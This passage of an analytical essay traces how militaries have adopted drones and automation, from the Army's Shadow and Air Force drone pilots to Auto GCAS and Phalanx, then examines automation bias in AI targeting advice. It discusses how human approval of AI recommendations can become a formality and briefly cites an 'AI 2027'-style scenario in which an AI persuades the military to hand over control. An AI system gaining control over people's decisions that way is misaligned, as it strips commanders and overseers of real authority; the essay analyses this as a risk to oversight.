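Steckler served in one of the new squadrons and remembers it differently. The Shadow took too long to launch to keep up with Apache crews, who could leave immediately. It couldn't fly in winds that the helicopters handled routinely, and it was so loud that soldiers compared it to a flying lawnmower. It also needed a solid runway, which soldiers sometimes had to build. Badly placed antennas made the link to the cockpit unreliable, and Apache crews were already busy. Some squadrons left their Shadows at home when they deployed to the Middle East. One company commander told Steckler that "more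 reliable and lethal" surveillance aircraft were already there.

These are engineering reasons, and a commander with no prejudice against drones would have made the same choice. Culture better explains why the Army chose the Shadow and how it treated the drone's operators. Officers with degrees and flight training led the helicopter platoons. The drone operators were enlisted soldiers with less training, low pay and the menial duties that came with their rank. Their platoon leaders did not need experience operating drones. When a Shadow crashed, the Army investigated almost as thoroughly as it would have for a crewed helicopter, which discouraged units from experimenting.

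In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, publicly called the pairing of crewed and uncrewed aircraft critical to future warfare, but he argued against buying many more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." He was saying fairly plainly that drones were welcome as long as they didn't replace helicopters.

Career interest kept the programme going. Superiors told officers who questioned the Shadow that the problem was poor leadership or lack of effort, while officers who persevered and reported success did well. Steckler's squadron was the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the Army's highest level of aerial gunnery, but only in an exercise arranged around the drone's limitations. In 2021 the Army named the squadron its top aviation battalion. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024,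 months after announcing that it would end the programme.

Officers have a career interest in telling senior leaders what they want to hear, which in this case was that a machine worked. If a future defence secretary made clear that autonomous weapons were the priority, officers would have the same reason to hide their doubts.

The Army retired the Shadow and disbanded the squadrons in 2025. Some Apache crews have since trained with Gray Eagles, but there are far fewer of these drones than helicopters, according to AviationPros' *Fort Carson Apache Pilots Collaborate with Gray Eagle Drones*.

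### From a strike drone to a flying tanker

The Navy's X-47B was a better machine than the Shadow, and it threatened more important people. It began landing automatically on carriers in 2013 and, according to Spataro and colleagues, hit the same spot so consistently that it dented the armoured deck. It could also fly for longer than a human pilot could endure.

Naval aviators receive a grade for every carrier landing and take great pride in their scores, according to one of them, Captain Markus Gudmundsson, in an interview for Grant's *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (2020). Another, Captain Edward McCabe, said that naval aviators had fought the X-47 and its planned successor until both aircraft went away. People working on J-UCAS, the joint programme that included the X-47, were said to pronounce the acronym "jackass".

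The successor was supposed to be a drone for surveillance and strikes, but its backers disagreed about which job mattered more. Senator John McCain, the secretary of the Navy and the Navy's top admiral wanted an aircraft that could attack heavily defended targets. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Navy's own aviation requirements office preferred a cheaper one, mainly for surveillance in safer airspace. Congress doubled the budget for 2016 to encourage the more ambitious version. A year later Congress and the Pentagon cancelled the project and moved the money to a refuelling drone, which became the MQ-25 Stingray. As planned, the MQ-25 carries no weapons or surveillance equipment. It refuels crewed fighters, which would otherwise have to use some of their flights to refuel each other.

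Spataro and colleagues blame aviators for this outcome. In 2022, aviators commanded five of the nine carrier strike groups and the US Pacific Fleet. Spataro's team also examined the leaders of its own air wing and found that nearly 52 per cent were graduates of the Navy's elite weapons or test-pilot schools, compared with 19.9 per cent of all naval aviators. One air wing is a small sample, but the figures suggest that the people who rise are the best at flying, a skill that drones make less valuable. Two of the three authors flew in F/A-18s themselves, so being an aviator doesn't determine an officer's view of drones.

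Grant's interviews turned up little hostility among Navy helicopter pilots toward the Fire Scout, the service's unmanned helicopter. It didn't compete for their missions, and in its early years the Navy didn't ask them to fly it. The strike drone competed with fighter pilots for missions and money, and would have made some of them supervise it from a screen. Career interest can explain the difference, but a general Navy dislike of drones can't, because both groups belonged to the same service. Fighter pilot culture might also explain it, since fighter pilots have their own beliefs about who matters.

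The Navy also had legitimate reasons for hesitating. It had never settled what the strike drone was for, and a carrier has little room for another type of aircraft with its own spare parts and mechanics. Grant found that the X-47B's technology led fairly directly to the MQ-25. The Navy kept much of the automation and used it in a supporting role. Similarly, Byrnes (2020), in *Synchronizing Change and Air Force Culture*, observed that fighter pilots can more easily accept a robot as a "loyal wingman" that accompanies a crewed aircraft.

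A machine that starts in a supporting job may later take on others. Navy leaders have told Congress that the MQ-25, a refuelling drone, might later carry sensors or weapons. By the time such a drone takes on new jobs, its crews and mechanics will have an interest in expanding its role.

### What happened to the people who flew drones

The Air Force's drone pilots are the clearest test of whether a new career path ends resistance. Senior Air Force officers responded with "scoffing laughs" when the Navy briefed them on the Predator in the 1990s, according to an account quoted by Robert Kinney and David Rayman in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, still fought to take over the programme, and succeeded in 1997. Kinney and Rayman see fear of losing a mission to another service as a recurring motive for the Air Force, which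 fits Builder's theory.

Drone crews then spent years in a job that did little for their careers. In a 2013 paper for the Brookings Institution, Colonel Bradley Hoagland calculated that over the previous five years the Air Force had promoted drone pilots to major at a rate 13 per cent lower than their peers. Some squadrons had sent their weaker pilots to fly drones, and wartime demand for Predator patrols left crews little time for the courses that promotion boards expect officers to complete, so the gap doesn't prove that the boards disliked drones. Whatever the cause, it gave young pilots a reason to choose other aircraft.

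The Air Force responded in 2015 with bonuses, more crews and a promise of normal promotion rates, according to Kinney and Rayman. In 2019 GAO reported that drone pilots' promotion rates had been broadly similar to those of other Air Force pilots since 2013, so the rates had begun to recover before the announcement. Most drone pilots were still in junior ranks, so few could yet influence what the Air Force bought.

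By 2020 the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, had more tactical aviators than any other Air Force aircraft. If standing depended only on career interest, its pilots should have had roughly equal standing by then. Byrnes, an Air Force major, described an event that year at which a general called for new ways to produce pilots. When a colonel suggested retraining drone crews to fly fighters, the general dismissed the idea, citing the limits of the same training system he had just proposed to replace. Ability was a poor reason to refuse, because Air Force medical researchers had found no appreciable cognitive difference between drone pilots and other pilots.

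The culture seems to have persisted here even after promotions changed. But Byrnes also suggests a more practical motive: experienced fighter pilots might have left if the Air Force had treated drone pilots as interchangeable with them. The general may have been trying to keep those pilots rather than acting on a prejudice of his own.

Outsiders had limited success speeding this up. Congress ordered the Air Force to train enlisted drone pilots, as the other services did. The Air Force began with the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone that largely flies itself and already had more than enough officers. Like the unspent $50 million, this fits poorly with Posen's theory, because civilians can make a service act but the service often decides how much it does.

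### Usefulness and money

Grant, an Air Force officer, warns against overstating the role of culture. Grant compared ten Air Force and Navy drone programmes between 1991 and 2015, from the small Pioneer, which spotted targets for battleships, to stealthy strike aircraft. For each, Grant traced the decisions that led the service to adopt or reject the drone and asked whether practical need, institutional politics or culture best explained them.

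The services adopted drones that solved a recognised military problem, used sufficiently mature technology and received steady funding. When a programme's funding disappeared or fell sharply for more than a year, its goals changed too. Service culture strengthened or weakened adoption but rarely decided the outcome. Grant thinks people overrate culture because cultural hostility often appears alongside other causes, and because "the pilots killed it" is an easier story than one about bandwidth and budgets. DarkStar, a stealthy surveillance drone that the Air Force rejected, had an unstable shape and experimental software, and no threat at the time required it.

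Grant's study includes no Army programmes, many of its Navy interviewees were people Grant could easily reach at the Naval Postgraduate School, and weighing the causes against each other took a good deal of judgment. Usefulness and money also depend partly on culture. Fighter pilots help decide which problems the Air Force recognises, and admirals already committed to crewed fighters helped set the budget in which the strike drone had to compete. A cultural preference could therefore appear in Grant's evidence as a lack of funds.

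Even so, some of Grant's findings support Rosen. Drones gained acceptance when respected mid-ranking officers from the dominant group began to lead drone units, and gained more as officers from the new career fields rose in rank.

If Grant is mostly right, culture is a weak barrier to AI that is plainly useful and well funded. Scharre estimates that only 5 percent of spending on research, development and procurement went to unmanned systems in 2014. The Pentagon's latest budget request includes a record $54.6 billion for autonomous systems, according to Steckler. Autonomy would also solve a problem that jamming creates for commanders.

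### Autonomous Warfare Command as a test of Rosen's theory

Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could give officers who work with robots the career path that drone crews lacked. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Combatant commands are the top-level headquarters that direct forces from several services. Each service will also set up its own component command beneath it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

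Vincent obtained a schedule that the team building the command issued on 30 November. It set 4 December as the date for instructing the services on robotics career fields and ratings (the Navy's term for enlisted specialities). No such instructions had become public by 5 December. The team is to consult Congress on the command's legal powers by the end of December and send President Trump a nominee for its four-star commander by 7 January 2027. The Pentagon has approved the command's mission, but Congress has not yet authorised it.

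As written, the plan contains much of what Rosen's theory requires. It has a theory of victory, in which large numbers of cheap machines defeat expensive weapons, and it would create new specialities with a four-star post at the top.

The project mainly lacks sponsorship by respected senior officers. Hegseth, a political appointee, ordered it. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, and its chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, is a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. So far this resembles Posen's account, in which civilians impose change with help from unconventional insiders. Appointing an admired fighter pilot or submariner as commander could change that and would reassure the services, but such a person might also steer the command towards machines that support crewed aircraft and ships.

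Creating a headquarters is easier than controlling promotions. Each service runs its own promotion boards, so infantry officers and pilots could still decide which robotics specialists are promoted. US Special Operations Command has had its own budget since the 1980s but still depends on the services to promote its people. Hegseth wants "service-like authorities" for the new command, and its influence over its specialists' careers will depend largely on whether those authorities include any say over promotions.

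American officers usually need more than twenty years to reach the rank of general or admiral, so a lieutenant who enters a robotics field in 2027 would probably not get there before about 2050. The Pentagon could shorten the wait by moving experienced people into robotics from other fields. Steckler suggests paying aviators to transfer, since the Army is cutting 6,500 aviation posts over two years. Existing efforts are small. The Army's new robotics technicians will serve only at brigade level and above, and its programme for commissioning technology experts directly has produced fewer than 50 officers a year.

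Rosen's theory would gain support if robotics officers won promotion at normal rates and began to command important units, and if resistance to autonomous weapons then faded. If they won promotion but other officers still kept machines in minor roles, Builder's view would look closer to the truth. A new defence secretary could abandon the command before anyone learned much from it.

### Whether officers who command machines would give up authority

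Officers whose careers depend on autonomous weapons will probably want more of them and fewer rules that slow them down. They also have a reason to let the weapons choose targets within limits, because one officer can then command hundreds of machines. The captain at the port would welcome software that let three operators fight sixty drones. But if an AI system received standing authority over the whole coast, the captain would have nothing left to command. Officers therefore have a career interest in autonomy up to the point where it starts to replace them.

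The Air Force's drone community shows how a new group can defend its role in operating a machine. The service insisted on calling its drones "remotely piloted aircraft", gave the crews flight suits and joysticks, and delayed the technology that would have let one person fly several drones at once. Robotics officers may likewise argue that a swarm needs a skilled human commander, even after software has become better at the job.

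Concern for jobs doesn't explain all of the reluctance. McCabe told Grant that people in the Navy wanted a human in control of any armed drone, and that most would not accept one if there was even a chance of losing contact with it. Militaries have long used missiles that can't be recalled after launch, but Grant thinks these differ because a person has already identified the target. If that is right, officers would object to a machine that chose its own targets even if it threatened no one's promotion, and this objection may outlast the other forms of resistance in the evidence. But the interviews were about drones of the 2000s and 2010s, and a generation that grows up with more capable software may feel differently.

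Career interest leads officers to protect their posts more than their control over decisions. A captain who approves every recommendation an AI system makes keeps the same rank, pay and command, even though the software now determines what to shoot. Nobody in the chain of command has therefore lost anything that would make them object.

The officers who would lose their posts to AI also don't decide whether to adopt it. A general who gave an AI system standing authority over the coast would make the captains unnecessary long before the system threatened the general's own job. The Army's aviators objected to losing 6,500 positions, but that didn't save the positions. Middle-ranking officers can delay a machine's adoption by using it badly or leaving it behind, as they did with the Shadow, but this works best when the machine works poorly.

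Ambitious officers may even compete to delegate decisions to AI. If a headquarters measures its units by how many targets they strike, a commander who stops to question the software will look slower than one who doesn't. A promotion board that sees only the results would have trouble telling an officer who chose targets well from one who let the software choose them.

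## How long earlier military automation took to be accepted

Sceptics point out that reluctant officers have delayed useful machines before, but the length of a delay depends on where one starts counting. A fair comparison counts from a working demonstration, when the equipment first did its job in realistic conditions, to routine use, when ordinary units relied on it in their normal work. This measure misses any years in which a service that disliked a technology delayed its demonstration by underfunding it.

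### Continuous-aim gunfire

Before 1898, a naval gunner on a rolling ship estimated the range, set the barrel's elevation with a small wheel, and left it there. He looked through open sights and waited for the ship's roll to bring them onto the target. Because of his reaction time, he had to decide to fire while the sights were still slightly off, by a margin he had learned from long practice. Some guns had telescopes lashed to the barrel, but the recoil drove the eyepiece into the gunner's eye.

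On a rough day in 1898, Captain Percy Scott of the Royal Navy noticed that one gunner on HMS *Scylla* was shooting better than the rest. The man was unconsciously working the wheel back and forth to keep the gun on the target. Scott changed the gears so that any gunner could do this, mounted the telescope so that the barrel's recoil didn't move it, and rigged a small moving target at the muzzle for daily practice. Within a year the ship was setting records.

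An American junior officer, William Sims, learned the method from Scott in 1900 and sent Washington thirteen reports on it over two years. The historian Morison (1950) describes the Navy Department's response. The department at first filed the reports and forgot them, and cockroaches ate some. Then the Bureau of Ordnance replied that continuous aim was impossible, although some American ships were already using it. The bureau argued that five men could not move a six-inch gun fast enough to cancel out a roll of five degrees in ten seconds, but it had tested this on dry land. At sea, a gun's inertia tends to keep it pointing the same way while the ship rolls around it, so the crew has much less work to do.

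Finally, officials accused Sims of falsifying evidence. He wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home in late 1902 and put him in charge of target practice. In 1899, five American ships had fired for five minutes each at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and hit it twice. In 1905, one gunner scored fifteen hits in one minute at the same range.

The delay lasted about four years from Scott's demonstration, and Sims spent two of them arguing with Washington. Resistance caused almost all of it, since the necessary parts already existed and rifled guns had been on ships for at least forty years. The men who rejected the idea had designed the equipment Sims was criticising, and their navy had just beaten Spain with the old method, although only 121 of its 9,500 shots had hit. Morison also thinks officers sensed, correctly, that better gunnery would rearrange their society, and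 gunnery officers did soon gain influence and promotions.

Continuous aim let most men learn a skill that had belonged to a gifted few, but it didn't automate anything. The gunner still aimed and fired, and had more to do with his hands than before. The case shows how a service may treat an improvement that upsets its hierarchy, but it is weak evidence of whether officers will let a machine make decisions.

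### The intercontinental missile and the bomber

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) carries a nuclear warhead thousands of miles without a crew. In *Developing the ICBM* (1976), Edmund Beard argued that the United States could have built one "considerably earlier" if the Air Force had been less attached to bombers. The Air Force cancelled its first ICBM project in 1947 but kept some winged missiles, which looked more like aircraft. It revived the ICBM in 1951 but still spent most of its missile money on winged missiles. According to *White vs. LeMay* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the bomber command insisted in 1953 that crewed flight should stay a priority "regardless of the missile program". Its commander, General Curtis LeMay, objected heatedly when the Air Force's vice chief made the ICBM the top priority in May 1954.

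Gainor (2011), in *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, disputes Beard's explanation and argues that the main obstacles were heavy warheads and immature rockets. *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2005) reports that early atomic bombs weighed five tons and were effective within about half a mile, but a missile fired 5,000 miles might have landed 75 miles from its target. The 1951 design it describes had to carry 8,000 pounds and land within 1,500 feet, which might have required a rocket 160 feet long.

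The hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in 1952, made the problems of weight and accuracy much easier to solve. Scientists said they could build a one-megaton warhead that weighed only 1,500 pounds. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of a bomb's power, so a one-megaton bomb, fifty times as powerful as an early 20-kiloton weapon, does similar damage about 3.7 times as far away, at nearly two miles instead of half a mile. The Air Force relaxed the accuracy requirement to two or three miles, and the planned rocket shrank to 75 feet.

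In the Soviet Union, the army's artillery arm controlled ballistic missiles and had no bomber pilots to protect, yet according to Gainor the Soviet government also waited until 1954 to approve an ICBM. The Soviets flew their missile successfully in August 1957, only four months before the Americans did, which suggests that bomber culture did not delay the American missile by many years. It may still have caused some delay, and the general who ran the American programme believed that the Soviets had started well before him.

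The first American ICBM, Atlas, flew successfully in December 1957 and entered service in September 1959. By 1964 the Air Force had as many ICBMs on alert as bombers. Acceptance therefore took less than two years from that flight if it means entry into service, or about seven if it means matching the number of bombers on alert. The first ICBM project began in 1946, thirteen years before Atlas entered service, but most of the extra time was spent making the weapon possible. LeMay stopped opposing ICBMs when a much better one, Minuteman, became available.

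The Air Force also presented the missile in terms that pilots could accept. *Killer Robots* (Hamel, 2018), an Air Force officer's thesis, quotes an official who told test pilots in 1957 that missiles were "complementary to, rather than a replacement for the manned aircraft". Missiles nevertheless took over much of the bomber crews' work. But the president still decided whether to launch them, so they are a precedent for replacing crews but not for replacing commanders.

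### Automatic carrier landing

On 12 August 1957, a Navy jet landed on the carrier USS *Antietam* while its pilot kept his hands off the controls. The ship's radar tracked the jet, a computer compared its position with the ideal path to the deck, and the ship radioed corrections to the autopilot. Another device controlled the throttle. In June 1963, two fighters landed on USS *Midway* the same way, using production equipment.

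Yet for decades afterwards, Navy pilots flew most of their landings by hand, partly for practical reasons. The early electronics needed a lot of maintenance, and a hands-off landing required the ship's radar, the radio link and the autopilot all to work at once. If one failed close to the deck, the pilot had seconds to take over, and a pilot who always used the automatic system would be out of practice. Pilots also took pride in their landing grades. Since both motives led pilots to land by hand, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the delay.

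The Navy never had to settle the argument, because a pilot could either let the system land the aircraft or fly by hand while the system displayed the corrections.

Software that left the pilot in charge changed normal practice. From about 2016, Navy F/A-18 pilots began using Precision Landing Mode, in which the flight computer holds the aircraft on the glide path and the pilot makes a few small adjustments instead of constant ones. Pilots welcomed it. In 2025 the Navy stopped requiring most student jet pilots to land on a carrier before earning their wings. Assisted landing therefore became routine almost sixty years after the *Antietam* demonstration, and fully hands-off landing is still not the normal method for crewed jets.

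### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground. They may lose track of which way is up, or pass out when a hard turn drains the blood from their heads. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes three-quarters of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into terrain. The laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes.

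The system predicts the aircraft's path from satellite positioning and altitude data and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and hands back control. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who passed out in a turn and fell from more than three miles up to below 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor called for him to recover, got no response, and watched the jet level off by itself.

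The hard part is deciding when to intervene. Suppose a jet dives at an angle θ and a steady speed *v*, then pulls out at 5 g. Ignoring the time it takes to roll upright and begin the pull, the height it loses is:

*h* = (*v*² ÷ *g*) × ln[(5 − cos θ) ÷ 4]

As Air & Space Forces Magazine explains, Auto GCAS calculates the time left before impact and intervenes only at the last moment, rather than at a fixed height. At 300 metres per second, a jet needs about 1,080 metres to pull out of a 60-degree dive but only about 35 to pull out of a 10-degree dive. A system that always acted at 1,080 metres would interrupt every low-level mission, while one that always acted at 35 metres would be useless in a steep dive.

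Fighter pilots were among the early opponents of the F-16's automatic collision avoidance system, according to Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*. They had good reason to fear false activations. The F-16 already had a system that told pilots to pull up, and one pilot recalls in Fighter Sweep that it gave nuisance alarms and false commands. A pilot can ignore a false alarm, but a system that wrongly takes the controls at low level or in close formation could cause the crash it is meant to prevent.

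The designers answered these fears with three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must never endanger the aircraft or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. It must also not interrupt low flying, attacks on ground targets or dogfights. Preventing a crash comes last because pilots would switch off or distrust a system that broke the first two rules. Waiting until the last moment helps the system avoid interfering, since a pilot who is awake and paying attention will normally have pulled up already.

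Authority was a harder problem because pilots insisted on the final say. The test team at first let them override the system at any time. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog, one of the testers, as saying the team changed its mind because an override in the wrong direction lasting only 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. In an emergency, overriding the system could therefore kill the pilot.

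The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force stopped the programme because of a study of crashes involving disoriented pilots. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study had counted crashes without including the flying hours needed to calculate how often they happened. When Mapes added the hours, he concluded that the system addressed more than three-quarters of deaths in fighters and would save $65 in aircraft for every dollar spent. Testers finished in 2010 after 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Shapiro.

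The Air Force fielded Auto GCAS in September 2014, more than twenty years after it first worked. Pilots' opposition contributed to the delay, as did the flawed study and the need for digital flight computers, which many older F-16s lacked.

The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm said in early December that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force had once expected it to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service. Israel is buying it, and the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week. Taiwan asked the head of the US Air Force to speed up installation on Taiwanese jets after an F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reported.

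Auto GCAS has standing authority to take the controls without waiting for permission. It can do so only to avoid the ground, for a few seconds at a time, and it can't fire weapons.

### How much of the delay was resistance

| Case | Working demonstration | Routine use | Delay | Main causes | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous-aim gunfire, US Navy | 1898 | About 1902 | About 4 years | Resistance | President Roosevelt |
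| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | 1959; level with bombers by 1964 | 2 to 7 years | Mostly building the force; heavy warheads had delayed the demonstration | Lighter warheads, then better missiles |
| Automatic carrier landing | 1957 | From about 2016, with the pilot still flying | Almost 60 years | Unreliable equipment, fear of losing skills, pride | Software that assists the pilot |
| Auto GCAS | Early 1990s | 2014 | More than 20 years | Flawed study, older computers, pilots' opposition | New crash analysis and testing |

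Delay supports the sceptical case only if it was caused by resistance rather than immature technology. The test is whether the service would have used a version that worked well. The US Navy had such a version in 1900 and rejected it, whereas the Air Force did not yet have an ICBM to reject in 1950.

By that test, the clearest case of resistance lasted only about four years, and the two longest delays had mixed causes. No one can say exactly how much of the sixty years of hand-flown landings was due to pride and how much to caution. Even technical objections may be a cover for resistance, as they were when the Bureau of Ordnance tested its gun on dry land. Mapes found that a flawed study was also behind the cancellation of Auto GCAS, but there is no evidence that its flaws were deliberate.

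In a scenario like *AI 2027*, where the military hands over control within months of hearing the AI's case, a four-year delay would still matter a great deal. History gives some support to sceptics who claim only that armed forces will move more slowly than this. But a delay of a few years is much weaker resistance than a refusal, and in the gunnery case one letter to a sympathetic president ended the delay.

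### Automation that militaries accepted quickly

These cases also have a selection problem. Historians write about continuous-aim gunfire because the Navy resisted it, and smooth adoptions are less interesting to write about, so a list of famous delays can't show that delay is normal.

The proximity fuze, by contrast, was accepted quickly. Anti-aircraft crews had to set an ordinary time fuze before firing, so they had to predict exactly when the shell would reach the aircraft. The proximity fuze used a tiny radio in the shell's nose, which sent out a signal and set off the shell when the echo showed that the aircraft was close enough. In August 1942 the cruiser USS *Cleveland* used these shells to destroy target drones in Chesapeake Bay. Five months later, in January 1943, another cruiser, USS *Helena*, shot down a Japanese dive bomber with them. Commanders kept the fuze out of ground fighting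 in Europe until December 1944 because they feared that Germany would copy it, not because they distrusted it.

Homing missiles spread quickly too. The Sidewinder, which steers towards the heat of an aircraft's engine, first hit a target drone in September 1953 and reached US Navy squadrons in 1956. The services became so confident in guided missiles that early versions of the F-4 Phantom fighter had no built-in gun. Over North Vietnam, only about one in ten of the Phantom's radar-guided Sparrow missiles destroyed its target, and the Air Force ordered a new version with a gun. The pilots' doubts about the missiles were better founded than the planners' enthusiasm, but they didn't stop the missiles from entering service.

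Both weapons act only after a person has decided to fire, and neither replaced anyone. Gunners still fired the improved shells, and pilots still got credit for their kills. These cases suggest that militaries may quickly accept automation that makes existing specialists more effective and leaves the decision to shoot with them.

The Phalanx gun, which protects warships from incoming missiles, is a partial exception to that rule. In automatic mode it finds a target, tracks it and opens fire without anyone approving the shot. The US Navy completed its operational trials in 1977 and began installing it in 1980. A crew has only seconds to respond to a missile skimming the waves, Phalanx shoots at machines rather than people, and no group of officers had built careers on doing its job by hand. Militaries can therefore give up human approval of each shot within a few years when the alternative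 is losing the ship.

If this pattern holds, the captain's thirty minutes of automatic fire at the port should meet little resistance. The historical record supports the sceptic on standing authority over the coast, which looks much more like the cases where acceptance was slow, because it displaces commanders and covers many decisions that people have time to make themselves.

However, examples chosen for being quick are no more representative than those chosen for being slow. Both lists omit machines that militaries rejected for good, since these have no date of acceptance, and the omission makes armed forces look more accommodating than they are. A proper test would follow every automated system that a service considered over some period, including the ones it dropped. Grant's comparison of drone programmes, which included several failures, comes closest.

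### Whether software updates will be faster

Much of the time in the older cases went to physical work. The Navy had to fit new gears and sights to its guns, and the Air Force had to build missiles and dig silos. A military can install an AI model on thousands of machines in a day if they already have suitable computers and a connection.

Being software sped up Auto GCAS's spread far more than its acceptance. AFRL calls it a software update, yet the Air Force took more than twenty years to field it. By 2016, about two years after the Air Force approved it, it was on more than 600 F-16s. It reached the F-35 in 2019, about five years ahead of an earlier plan. Older aircraft without digital flight computers had to wait for engineers to find another solution.

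The Air Force is now trying to make that first step quicker as well. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) describes six F-16s in Florida that fly with autonomy software added on top of their unchanged core electronics. One switch moves control between the pilot and the machine, and the pilot can always take over. Certification stays short because most of the aircraft has already passed. The same approach could give new abilities to weapons that units already own.

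Resistance would look different if autonomy grew through small updates. Fighter pilots in the 1990s could argue about Auto GCAS because it was a distinct system with its own name and budget. An update that lets a drone search for two hours instead of one, or recommend targets in a new category, may seem too minor to oppose. After twenty such updates, the drone could have far more freedom than anyone would have approved in one step. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review after substantial changes, but someone has to decide when the accumulated changes count as substantial.

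Software updates are also easier to reverse than new gears or silos, and an officer may accept one more readily if the old version can be restored quickly. The US Army cut back its reliance on the Patriot missile system's automatic mode after deadly mistakes in 2003. But returning to manual control works only while people can still do the job, which is one reason carrier pilots kept landing by hand.

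## When human approval becomes a formality

An AI system that only gives advice can gain power over a military's use of force without anyone granting it standing authority, contrary to the sceptic's first premise. If officers approve almost everything the system recommends, its recommendations determine most of what happens, even though every order is still issued in a person's name.

### How advice can settle the outcome

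When the system at the port marks one of forty radar tracks as a probable cruise missile, the captain can refuse the shot. But the software has also sorted the other thirty-nine into airliners, light aircraft and birds, and the captain has had no reason to look at those. The captain can veto only what the system recommends, so if one of those tracks is a second missile, the captain never gets to decide whether to fire at it.

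Time limits how far the captain can question the recommendation. With two minutes until impact, the captain can ask the radar operator about the object's height and check whether a flight is due, but can't find out why the software ruled out an airliner.

A headquarters that plans strikes days ahead has more time to check targets, but officers who check carefully will find fewer mistakes as the software improves. Suppose an officer needs twenty minutes to check a recommended target properly. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the officer finds a mistake about every three hours and twenty minutes. If one in a thousand is wrong, finding a mistake takes about 333 hours, or twenty-eight twelve-hour shifts. An officer who has found nothing in three weeks will be tempted to skim. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of automation in other fields, which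 found that people over-relied more on automation that was constantly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varied.

Refusing a target also takes more effort than approving it, because an officer can approve with a click but may have to explain a refusal to a superior. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) cites a New Yorker report that a user of Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, needed four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it. The count leaves out any thinking between clicks, but it gives an idea of how little a user who agrees with the software has to do.

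Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can make people act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a danger because the machine gave no alert. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject good advice because it came from a machine.

Over-reliance on automation has already contributed to deaths in war. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of human and machine failures in which an automated aid made an error and the units normally relied on the automatic settings.

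### Experiments on people who take AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, with seven or ten seconds to decide. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

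Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Random advice would have contradicted them about half the time, so they probably gave way in a little under half of the disagreements. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that complete beginners are wary, while people who know a little overestimate their understanding. If so, a short course on AI could make officers more deferential to it, even if a longer course would make them less so.

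The earlier study tested civilians with nothing at stake. In May 2025 Kahn and her co-authors gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from that study. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets switched to the AI's answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time when it was wrong, and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustments for differences between the groups. Without those adjustments, switches to a wrong answer made up 3.9 per cent of all the easier rounds with AI advice for cadets and 9.0 per cent for civilians.

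Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds, about the same as civilians. This figure probably overstates the cadets' distrust, because the totals behind it match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI and the participant already agreed. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer therefore seems to count as having rejected the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer.

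The cadets were also better at the task. They scored 77 per cent in practice, while the civilians scored 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the gap in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill alone doesn't explain it. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and whether it was an AI or a human made little difference. Judging an adviser by its testing is sensible, but it depends on an honest account of that testing, and the Pentagon has cut back its independent testing office.

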